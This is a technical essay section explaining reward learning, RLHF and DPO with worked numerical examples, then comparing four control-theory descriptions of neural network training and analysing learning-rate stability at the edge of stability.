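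If rewards supply so little information, a small number of adjustable weights should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to them. In reward training on two sets of maths problems, the smallest add-on, with 3 million weights, did as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. In supervised training on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and did worse than full training. Neither experiment measured the information directly, but both results fit the estimate.

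Rewards carry few bits of information, yet reward training often produces strong gains within ten steps, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. The essay's explanation is that most of the information in ordinary text concerns details that don't matter for the task, such as which of two synonyms comes next, while every bit of reward concerns success. The essay assumes that the reward is correct. Without that assumption, every bit concerns whatever the reward measures, which may not be the intended objective.

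A few hundred thousand bits can select among behaviours that pretraining has already made available, even though they can't specify how a model should behave in every situation. For example, ten well-chosen bits can pick one option out of 1,024. But they can't distinguish two options that earn identical rewards, such as the keyword filter and the intended rule in the refusal example.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

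No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can judge it, but they often find it easier to say which of two letters is better than to give each one a consistent score. The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, connects such choices to rewards:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the probability that A is preferred is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can only determine differences between rewards. This doesn't harm reward training, because subtracting the average reward on the same prompt removes any shared constant.

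To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses along with people's choices, and use the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each choice:

loss = −ln(probability of the choice that was made)

When the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69, and training pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.5. This magnitude is one minus the predicted probability of the observed choice, so it falls to about 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher. If three in four people prefer response A, the opposing gradients cancel on average when A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If everyone prefers A, the gradients never cancel, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

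A Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which can differ from how much better that response is. A trivial flaw that every annotator notices produces a larger reward gap than a serious error that most of them miss.

Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has read, though its scores can be wrong. Developers also use AI models to score responses directly, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe.

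### The best policy for a given reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually means the two-stage method of fitting a reward model to preferences and then training the policy on its scores. The second stage maximises the objective introduced earlier:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy‖reference)

This objective has an exact solution. Writing both terms as one sum gives:

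objective = sum over all responses of p(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(p(y) / ref(y))]

Here ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. Since r(y) equals β × ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

objective = −β × sum over all responses of p(y) × ln(p(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the values ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing them by Z produces a proper probability distribution:

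best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(policy‖best)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals best(y). Under this optimal policy, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

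Suppose that a response has a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, while all other responses have a reward of 0. Its probability under the optimal policy depends strongly on β:

| β | exp(1/β) | Optimal probability | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9955 | 4.56 |

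When β drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the response goes from rare to almost the only one the model produces, although its reward is the same. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that only the ratio of reward to β matters, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Developers choose β by experiment, and some programs adjust it automatically during training.

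The penalty also limits how far training can lower a response's probability. If the response in the table had a reward of −1 instead of 1, its optimal probability would be 0.0014 at β = 0.5 and about one in two million at β = 0.1. With finite rewards and a positive β, this probability never reaches zero.

Practical training may not get near the optimum, because the formula covers every possible response, while training uses only the responses it samples. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward 3 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.91. But a policy that starts at the reference model would need to sample about a trillion responses to find it once, unless updates on other responses happened to make it more likely.

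Training also uses a limited number of prompts. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain demanding conditions, the performance lost by training on only n prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many prompts would halve it. The rewards on the training prompts must be the true ones, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the prompts must eventually cover those features as more prompts are added. The refusal example violates the last condition, because its training requests always had both features or neither.

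### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF calculates a reward from preferences and then a policy from the reward. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives:

r(y) = β × ln(best(y) / ref(y)) + β × ln Z

Computing Z would require a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels in the difference. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of best(y) and fits it to people's choices:

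margin = β × [ln(p(preferred) / ref(preferred)) − ln(p(rejected) / ref(rejected))]

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−margin)))

This loss is the reward model's loss with the margin in place of the reward gap. The policy also serves as the reward model, and training needs no separate scoring network or newly sampled responses.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that people choose the preferred response, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. The margin has to reach 1.10 to represent a preference held by three people in four, which at β = 0.1 requires the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049. The factor is so large because, when β is small, small differences in reward correspond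 to large changes in probability, as in the table.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

If three-quarters of the labels for a pair favour A, DPO's gradients from the opposing labels cancel at a margin of 1.10. RLHF with a reward gap of 1.10 changes the odds by the same factor, so the two methods have the same effect. But many datasets contain only one label per pair, so the gradient never reaches zero and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

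Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods are equivalent only if every preference pair satisfies a condition:

ln(ref(preferred) / ref(rejected)) > −(reward gap) / β

The condition holds when RLHF's optimal policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, so the logarithm of their ratio is −3. With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, RLHF adds 1/0.5 = 2, which raises the logarithm to −1 and leaves the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. RLHF stops there because the penalty for diverging further from the reference model would outweigh the gain in reward, whereas DPO with a single label keeps increasing the ratio.

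For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs in a common preference dataset violated the condition. The reward gaps divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47 nats. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in length, since a longer response has more token probabilities to multiply and is usually less likely as a whole. The violation rate also depends on how the rewards are scaled, and scaling them up would have produced fewer violations. At the scale used, the average gap was 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that people choose the better response 50.5% of the time.

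Calling the condition a test of equivalence is also a problem, because it seems to determine only whether DPO and RLHF favour the same response, not whether they have the same optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra is valid whether or not the condition holds, and they attribute the disagreement between the two methods to DPO's margin growing without limit. But with one label per pair, DPO's margin also grows without limit on pairs that satisfy the condition, whereas RLHF's margin stops at a finite value on those pairs too.

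The analysis identifies a practical weakness in DPO. The loss measures improvement over the reference model, so it can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response. The pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks as the policy improves. If β is 0.1 and the reference model's log-ratio of preferred to rejected response is −47, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 by the time the policy's log-ratio reaches −0.5, just before the preferred response becomes more likely.

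To test this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. With a GPT-4.1 judge and a correction for length, the DPO models won between 15% and 17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational ability. A modified method, which requires an extra margin when the reference model assigns the responses low probability, won between 24% and 28%. With the ordinary reference model and an older judge, the modified method won only slightly more often than DPO, 26.6% to 25.1%. All of these tests used a single model with 8 billion weights.

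Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a different condition for DPO to find the same policy as RLHF. Assuming unlimited preference data with labels in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the two methods agree if some setting of the policy's weights can represent the true reward. The original derivation guaranteed that such a setting exists by assuming that the policy could represent any set of probabilities, but a real model has far fewer weights than possible responses.

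Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single weight w. The logits are w, −w and 0, and w starts at 0, so all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising w makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises w. At β = 2, w settles near 0.5, where the probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31 and the average reward is down to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower w to about −0.33 and raise the average reward to 2.13.

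The labels in this example are all accurate and unlimited in number. The outcome is bad because of which pairs the developers chose to compare. If they had compared all three pairs equally often, DPO would have lowered w as well. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant of DPO with extra adjustable variables that compensate for what the policy can't represent. They report that it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in tests on language models.

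RLHF has the advantage in that example because its reward model is accurate. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that the advantage can reverse. If the policy can represent the best behaviour but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO can still reach the optimum while RLHF learns from faulty scores. If both are limited, either method may do better. The paper also shows that DPO can need more data when only a few of many features affect the true reward. Training a separate reward model can take advantage of this, so that its error depends mainly on the few features that matter, while DPO's error grows with the total number of features.

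*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes another reason for RLHF's advantage in practice. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a reward model, which only has to learn to check, may need less data than a policy that has to learn to generate good responses directly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) disputes the related claim that the reward model implied by a DPO policy does worse on new data than a separate one because it must learn to generate as well as check. It proves that such a policy can score correct answers above incorrect ones while remaining almost as unlikely as the reference model to produce a correct answer. In an experiment, a billion-weight model learned to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start, without learning to generate them.

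## Four ways to describe training as control

Losses, rewards and preferences are all used to change the weights. Researchers who call this process control disagree about what the plant is. Some mean the layers of the network, others the calculation of the gradient, others the world in which the trained system acts, and others the language model as a whole. The choice of plant changes the meaning of every other part of the loop, so a statement like "training is open-loop control" can be true under one description and false under another.

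| Description | Plant | State | Control input | Set-point | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers as time steps | The network's layers | The values that one layer passes to the next | Each layer's weights | The correct output for every training input | None while the network runs |
| Optimiser as controller | The calculation that turns weights into a gradient | The weights at the current update | The weights, or the changes to them | A gradient of zero | Backpropagation on a minibatch |
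| Policy as controller | The environment in which the policy acts | The current situation in that environment | The policy's action | Usually none; a reward to maximise | Whatever the policy observes |
| Language model as plant | The language model | Its weights | Changes to its weights | Usually none; a reward to maximise | The reward model's scores for sampled responses |

The meaning of time changes too. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (Liu and Theodorou, 2019) uses the subscript t for the layers of a network in one part and for training iterations in another. A forward pass through a 100-layer network takes 100 time steps if each step is a layer, and none if each step is a training update.

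### Layers as time steps

If we treat each layer as a moment in time, the values arriving at a layer are the state of the system, and the layer's weights are the control that moves that state to its next value. Training then means finding a sequence of controls that takes every training input to its correct output.

The comparison with physical systems is closest for *residual networks*, in which each layer adds a correction to the values it receives:

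next values = values + step size × f(weights × values)

Here f is the transformation that each unit applies to its sum. Computers simulate a moving object with a formula of the same form, adding a small change to the object's position at each time step. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that a residual network with many layers and small steps therefore approximates a continuous motion, with the weights as a control signal that varies over time.

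The same description gives a second way to derive backpropagation. *Optimal control* is the branch of control theory that looks for the control inputs with the lowest total cost, and its standard tools produce the forward and backward passes without using the chain rule explicitly. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues present this derivation, which dates from the 1980s, for a network of any depth. The earlier network with one hidden unit is enough to follow it. Its input was 2, the hidden value h was u × input, and each logit was a weight v times h. The weight u was 0.5, the v weights were 2, 1 and 0, and the correct token was the second.

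The problem is to minimise the loss while every layer's values obey the network's equations. The method of *Lagrange multipliers* removes the constraints by multiplying each equation by a new variable and adding the result to the loss:

expanded loss = loss + a × (h − u × input) + sum over tokens k of b(k) × (logit k − v(k) × h)

The added terms are zero whenever the equations hold, so the expanded loss of an actual network equals its original loss. But h and the logits now count as free variables, and the slope with respect to every variable has to be zero at a minimum.

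Setting the slopes for a and the b variables to zero gives back the network's own equations, which are the forward pass. With these equations, h is 1 and the logits are 2, 1 and 0.

Setting the slope for each logit to zero gives b(k) = −(gradient of the loss on logit k). The three b values are therefore −0.665, 0.755 and −0.090.

Setting the slope for h to zero gives a = sum over k of b(k) × v(k), or −0.575. The hidden layer's multiplier depends on those of the layer after it, so the calculation has to run backward from the output.

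The last step is to compute the slope for each weight. The slope for u is −a × input, or 1.15, and the slopes for the v weights are −b(k) × h, or 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. These are the same gradients that backpropagation produced earlier.

At the optimum these last slopes would also have to be zero, and here they aren't. In principle, solving all the conditions together would give the best weights in one go. For a real network the equations are too interdependent to solve, as Rodríguez Abella and colleagues note, so developers move the weights a small step against the slopes, run both passes again and repeat. The multiplier a also shows how changing the hidden value affects the loss. Since a is −0.575, raising the hidden value by 0.01 would increase the loss by about 0.006.

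Optimal control can sometimes train networks that gradient descent can't. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues cite work that used Pontryagin's maximum principle, a more general optimality condition, to train networks whose weights can take only a limited set of values. These weights can't change in small steps, so ordinary gradient updates don't work on them.

### Why the result is open loop

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training as an open-loop control design problem, in which one control signal has to steer every training example at once. The control is open-loop because an ordinary trained network uses the same weights for every input. A feedback controller would instead choose each layer's weights based on the values arriving at that layer.

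This restriction can keep a network from matching its targets. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, and the inputs 1 and 2 should become 3 and 4. A controller that could react to the input would use a weight of 3 for the first input and 2 for the second, but an open-loop controller has to use the same weight for both. The weight with the smallest squared error is 2.2, which gives outputs of 2.2 and 4.4. If the network can also add an adjustable constant, a weight of 1 and a constant of 2 produce both targets exactly.

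Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report a theorem for the continuous version of residual networks. The theorem covers many common kinds of unit. For any finite set of training inputs, some control signal moves the inputs as close as desired to their targets. If the number of units in each layer is twice the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is larger, plus one, then for any continuous function, some signal also approximates it over a whole bounded region. For a function with three inputs and two outputs, that means seven units per layer.

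The theorem proves that good weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. The training data also contain targets only for the sampled inputs. In the small example, a weight of 1 and a constant of 2 turn an input of 3 into 5. If the developers wanted 7, their two examples would not have revealed the mistake.

The open-loop description fits some architectures less well. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, computes some of its matrices from the current input, so part of its processing reacts to the state. But training also fixes the parameters used to compute those matrices, and these parameters stay the same for every input.

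This description is mathematically sound, but it covers only the product of training, a signal chosen in advance. The search for that signal uses feedback, because every update depends on the loss that the previous weights produced. Describing the search as control requires measuring time in updates.

### The optimiser as a feedback controller

In *Advanced Simplicity*, Recht remarks that gradient descent is integral control. The remark draws on *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods* (Hu and Lessard, 2017), which treats the gradient calculation as the plant, with weights as its input and the gradient as its output. The controller has to find weights that bring the gradient to zero.

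But *A PID Controller Approach for Stochastic Optimization of Deep Networks* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2018) calls the same algorithm *proportional* control. Both descriptions are correct because they define the controller's output differently.

Suppose the loss is half of (w − 4)², so the gradient is w − 4. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first three gradients are −4, −2 and −1, so the weight changes by 2, 1 and 0.5, reaching 2, 3 and 3.5. Each change is half the current gradient with its sign reversed. An and colleagues treat this change as the output, so they describe gradient descent as proportional control, with the learning rate as the gain. Hu and Lessard treat the weight itself as the output. The weight is half the running total of the reversed gradients, which after three steps is half of 7, or 3.5, so they describe gradient descent as integral control.

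The label matters when someone wants to borrow a result from control theory. A proportional heater left the room 2 degrees too cold. A weight kept proportional to the reversed gradient would have a similar gap. With w = 0.5 × (4 − w), it would settle at 1.33 instead of 4, with a gradient of −2.67. Gradient descent doesn't have this gap, because a weight keeps its value between updates while a room loses heat. Calling the algorithm proportional means counting that storage as part of the plant. In the same way, a valve that opens in proportion to the shortfall will fill a tank completely if the tank doesn't leak.

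Developers sometimes add a leak on purpose through *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update to discourage large weights. If each update in the example also removes 5% of the weight, the weight settles at 3.64, where the gradient of the original loss is −0.36. With this leak, integral control no longer guarantees zero error for that loss.

### Momentum and derivative terms

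The two papers diverge further on *momentum*, a common addition to gradient descent:

velocity = 0.9 × old velocity − learning rate × gradient

new weight = old weight + velocity

An and colleagues call this proportional-integral control, because each change depends on the current gradient and a fading sum of earlier ones. Hu and Lessard call it integral control with a *lag compensator*, a filter that amplifies slow signals relative to fast ones. With the factor of 0.9, the filter multiplies the effect of a constant gradient by 10 but roughly halves the effect of one that flips sign at every step.

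Nesterov's method is a variant of momentum that computes the gradient a little ahead of the current weights. An and colleagues again find proportional and integral terms, with a larger proportional gain. Hu and Lessard rearrange the formula to include the difference between successive gradients, which adds a derivative term. They use this term to explain why Nesterov's method works on some losses where ordinary momentum can fail to converge.

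These labels have influenced the design of optimisers. An and colleagues argued that momentum makes weights overshoot because old gradients keep moving a weight in the same direction after it should have reversed. They added a term for the change in the gradient and reported up to 50% faster training on three image datasets, with competitive accuracy. Hu and Lessard suggested a plain PID controller without the lag filter. Researchers are still studying such methods, as the title of *Explicit Convergence Regions of PID-Damped Accelerated Gradient Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) indicates.

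### What counts as the error

A thermostat's error is the set-point minus the measurement. An and colleagues acknowledge that optimisers compute their updates from a gradient instead, and they treat the gradient as the error. The substitution is reasonable, but a gradient is neither the distance to the right answer nor the distance to the right weights.

Hasan and Holleman (2021), in *Training Neural Networks Using the Property of Negative Feedback*, built a loop more like a thermostat. The label is the set-point, the network's prediction is the measurement, and the weights are the controller's output. They borrowed the idea from analogue circuits, where a strong feedback loop around a component can find the input that makes the component produce a desired output. Here the component is the network and the unknown input is its weights.

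Such a controller still needs the correct direction for each weight change. Suppose a network multiplies an input of −2 by a weight of 0 and the label is 6. The error is 6, but raising the weight would lower the prediction and increase the error. Hasan and Holleman therefore multiply the error by the sign of the weight's effect on the prediction, which gives −6 and moves the weight down toward the correct value of −3. Multiplying by the size of the effect as well gives 6 × −2 = −12, which is the negative gradient of half the squared error, so gradient descent is a special case of their method.

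Because the method uses only the sign, it can train units whose output jumps, such as those in the 1958 perceptron. In a test on handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers reached 94% accuracy, which is modest for that task, and the result depended on how the initial weights were set. Few developers would choose this method over backpropagation, but it shows that label minus prediction can serve as the error if something else supplies the direction.

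### How well the optimiser comparison holds

Treating the optimiser as the controller fits the arithmetic of training best of the four descriptions. The loop is closed while training runs, because new weights produce a new gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the weights again. The set-point is a gradient of zero, and developers can measure how far the current gradient is from it.

The plant in Hu and Lessard's analysis is unusual, though, because all the memory is in the controller. A room's temperature depends on all the heat that entered it earlier, whereas the gradient depends only on the current weights. Training also has no outside disturbance comparable to the weather, and its random variation comes mainly from the choice of minibatch.

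A bigger difference concerns the target. Hu and Lessard say the key issue is that nobody knows in advance which weights have a zero gradient. They also assume that exactly one setting of the weights does, which would mean that a controller that reaches a zero gradient has found the right weights. The assumption fails for the refusal model, where the intended rule and the keyword filter both gave a gradient of zero.

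### The policy as a controller

In reinforcement learning, the comparison with control usually refers to the policy. Its actions are the control inputs, and the environment is the plant. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a parallel to optimal control, with a reward to maximise instead of a cost to minimise. It also traces the term "reinforcement learning" to the 1960s, when engineers were looking for ways to adapt controllers by trial and error.

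Lambert's learned thermostat fits this description exactly. A language model that answers a single question fits it less well, because the environment only appends each token the model chooses. That makes the plant perfectly predictable and leaves the model with only its own earlier tokens to react to.

The comparison is stronger for a model that uses tools. Suppose a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads an error message and edits the file again. The files and the computer are the plant, the edits are the control inputs, and the test output is a measurement. The agent can correct a failed edit without any change to its weights, so it is closed loop from one action to the next, although its network is still open loop from layer to layer.

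As with the learned thermostat, this loop is separate from the training loop, and the training reward is usually absent once the agent is in use. For example, an agent trained with rewards from hidden tests never sees those tests and can react only to tests it can run.

A reward also specifies less than a set-point does. Lambert's thermostat earned the same reward at 68.5°F as at 70°F, so training did not push it toward exactly 70°F. If the designers wanted exactly 70°F, they would have to base the reward on the difference from 70°F.

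Engineers who design an optimal controller usually begin with equations for the plant, which they can also use to check that the closed loop will be stable. Nosrati and colleagues describe Q-learning, introduced in 1989, as a milestone because it learns directly from feedback without an explicit model of the environment. This makes learning possible where nobody can write down the equations, but it also removes the usual starting point for a proof of stability.

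### The language model as the plant

Researchers often treat the language model itself as the plant in RLHF. According to Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, the reward model supplies the feedback signal, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to change the plant's parameters. They write that this closes the loop between what the model generates and human intent. Nosrati and colleagues describe the same loop with the model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller.

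In the standard two-stage method, human intent enters the training loop only indirectly, through a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. If the policy starts to produce a kind of response that nobody compared, that response gets whatever score the reward model happens to give. People can correct the score only if the developers stop and collect new comparisons, which is a separate and much slower loop.

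The control input is also unusual. A heating controller changes only how much heat enters a room, whereas reward training changes the parameters of the system it controls, which is why its effects last after the corrections stop.

The loop also lacks a set-point that anyone can observe directly. Training with a KL penalty has an optimal policy, but developers can't compute it for a real model. They can watch the average reward rise, but they can't measure how far the model still is from that policy.

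Runtime steering is a different feedback loop from training. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adjusts a model's internal values while it processes a prompt and leaves its weights unchanged.

### Perrier's linear model

Most accounts of the language model as a plant stop at naming the parts. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, goes further and writes down equations. Perrier argues that alignment research needs formal control theory, and proposes a stack of ten layers at which people can control an AI system, from hardware up to regulation. To show how two layers of the stack could work together, Perrier offers what the paper calls a toy model, which links the training process to the model's behaviour:

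next weights = weights − update + noise

behaviour score = c · weights + noise

The score might measure toxicity, for instance. The vector c contains one number for each weight, and c · weights is the sum of each weight times its number. The cost at each step has two terms, one for the squared distance between the weights and a target w* and one for the squared size of the update. Control engineers call this a *linear-quadratic regulator* because the equations are linear and the costs are quadratic. It is popular because it has an exact solution.

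With one weight and both costs set to 1, the solution takes a few lines. Let e be the weight minus w*, and suppose that the lowest possible total cost from now on is P × e² for some number P. An update of size u leaves an error of e − u, so:

P × e² = lowest value over u of [e² + u² + P × (e − u)²]

The best update is u = e × P / (1 + P). Putting this back into the equation gives P² = P + 1, so P is 1.618. Each update is therefore 0.618 times the current error and leaves 0.382 of it. If w* is 10 and the weight starts at 0, the weight moves to 6.18, 8.54, 9.44 and 9.79.

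The feedback law printed in the paper needs a small correction. It computes the update from the weight itself, but it should use the difference between the weight and w*. If the target were 10, the law as printed would move a weight already there to 3.82 and then to 1.46.

The corrected law is gradient descent on half the squared distance to w*, with a learning rate of 0.618. The linear-quadratic solution here has the same form as ordinary training, but Perrier's controller computes the error by subtracting w* from the current weights, while real training computes a gradient from data because nobody knows w*. A developer who knew w* could copy those weights into the network and skip training. The controller in the example approaches w* gradually only because its objective penalizes large updates.

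### What the linear model takes as known

Perrier also takes c as known. This vector determines how much the behaviour score changes with each weight, whatever the other weights are. In a real network, the effect of a weight depends on the other weights and on the prompt, so c would have to change after every update and from one prompt to the next. Backpropagation can compute the current c, but only for prompts that the developers have.

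The model also requires the spread of the noise in both equations, how heavily to penalise errors relative to updates, and a target value for the score. A single target such as "toxicity below 0.1" can represent the intended objective only if someone can score everything that matters about the trained system's behaviour, in every situation, on that one scale.

On the other hand, Perrier treats the model's weights as hidden, even though developers have every weight stored in a file. The paper adds a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, on the grounds that the weights are not directly observed when the model is in use. Given the assumptions, control theory guarantees that the filter and the controller together minimize expected cost. But developers' uncertainty is about how the weights will make the model behave, not about their values.

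Even for its stated purpose, the filter would work poorly with more than one weight. In the refusal example, the score for a harmful request that contains a violent word was w1 + w2, which is Perrier's second equation with both entries of c equal to 1 and no noise. The intended rule (1, 0) and the keyword filter (0, 1) both give a score of 1. Since the weights in Perrier's model stay constant between updates, measuring the same score again gives no information about the difference between w1 and w2. Control engineers call such a system *unobservable*. If training noise affects each weight separately, uncertainty about the difference grows with every update, and the filter never reaches the steady state that Perrier's formula assumes.

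In this example, also scoring the frozen-program request would be enough to determine both weights. For a network with billions of weights, the developers would need to know which additional requests to score, which is the same problem they had without control theory.

Perrier anticipates the objection that neural networks are too large and too nonlinear for such equations. He replies that control theory includes methods for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can provide useful safety bounds. One such method, *robust control*, tolerates errors in the model of the plant but needs a limit on their size. Perrier does not give a limit for errors in predicting how an update changes a language model's answers to untested prompts.

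## Stability, step size and delay

Integral action removes an error only if the loop settles. A training loop can fail to settle when its steps are too large or its gradients are out of date. Training is *stable* if a small disturbance to the weights stays small over later updates, and *unstable* if it keeps growing. In the worst case, instability makes the loss rise without limit.

### The classical limit on the learning rate

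Suppose the loss is 5 × w², for a single weight w whose best value is 0. The gradient is 10 × w, so it changes by 10 for each unit of w. This rate of change is the *curvature* of the loss. One step of gradient descent gives:

new w = w − learning rate × 10 × w = (1 − 10 × learning rate) × w

Every step multiplies the error by the same factor. Starting from an error of 1:

| Learning rate | Factor | Error after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Size of error after 20 steps |
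|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.000001 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.73 | 0.12 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | 6.7 |

The error shrinks if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which here requires a learning rate below 0.2. In general:

learning rate < 2 / curvature

Above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started. The same rule applied to the heated room. The factor there was 0.9 minus the strength of the heater's response, so it reached −1 at a strength of 1.9.

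A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction the weights can move. The largest curvature, called the *sharpness*, limits the learning rate for the whole network. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the errors in the two directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At 0.11 the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, and the run diverges even though the second error shrinks slightly faster. Momentum with the usual factor of 0.9 raises the limit on the learning rate to 3.8 divided by the sharpness.

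### Training at the edge of stability

The sharpness changes as the network learns, so a learning rate that starts below the limit may not stay below it. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers with gradients computed on the full training set, and found that the sharpness tended to rise as long as training was stable. In one network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

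At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on the sharpness is 200. When the sharpness of a small network reached that value, the weights began to swing increasingly widely along the sharpest direction, as the classical rule predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then resumed falling, with many short rises, and the sharpness stayed at about 200, although the classical rule predicts that the run should have diverged. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the *edge of stability*.

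Cutting the learning rate in the middle of a run raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped at the new limit, so the learning rate had been limiting it. Training can stay below the limit throughout, but this is slow. One network needed 3,700 steps at a stable learning rate and only 1,000 at a larger one.

### Why the run does not diverge

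Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found that the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. A loss with two weights, x and v, is enough to see how:

loss = ½ × v × x² − v

The weight x is the position across a valley, and v is the curvature of the valley's walls. The last term stands for the rest of the loss, which in this example falls as v rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent gives:

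new x = (1 − 0.1 × v) × x

new v = v + 0.1 × (1 − x²/2)

While x is small, v grows by about 0.1 per step. Once v passes its limit of 20, x changes sign at every step and grows. Because v depends on x², the sign changes don't affect it, and it starts to fall once x is more than about 1.4 from the centre of the valley.

If v starts at 20 and x at 0.1, after 25 steps v has risen to 22.2 and x is 1.5 from the centre. After 32 steps v is back below 20 and x is at its farthest from the centre, 4.6. After 38 steps v has fallen to 16.6 and x is 1.0 from the centre. Then v begins to rise again.

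Damian and colleagues show that the same effect appears in a large class of losses once the approximation includes how curvature varies. They call it a negative feedback loop and compare its equations to those for predator and prey populations. A real network keeps learning in its other directions during the swings. Overall, training approximates minimising the loss under the constraint that the sharpness stays at or below 2 divided by the learning rate.

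The analysis covers one unstable direction at a time and assumes that the sharpness tends to rise. Why it rises is less clear. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the rise as a property of the model that appears only under certain conditions, including a learning rate small enough to allow it.

Training therefore contains a feedback loop that nobody designed, in addition to the one between weights and gradient described earlier. The learning rate acts much like a set-point, determining the value around which the sharpness hovers. But this loop regulates the shape of the loss around the weights and has no direct connection to how the model should behave.

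*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the analysis by averaging over the swings. In the two-weight example, x averages about zero, and v can hold steady only if x² averages 2. A *central flow* is an equation for the smooth path that remains after averaging. The measured loss is the loss along this path plus a contribution from the swings. The loss along the path falls steadily, even while the measured loss is rising.

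The derivation is informal, but the flows accurately predicted smoothed loss curves for several kinds of network. The flows apply only to training on the full dataset at every step, and developers do not train language models that way.

### Evidence from language models

Language models usually train on minibatches with Adam, and both change the limit. Adam divides each weight's step by √s, so the relevant sharpness is measured after that rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that Adam's momentum also raises the limit on this sharpness. With a momentum factor of 0.9, the limit rises from 2/η to 38/η, where η is the learning rate. For plain minibatch training, *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites evidence that it is the curvature along the minibatch gradients that hovers near the limit.

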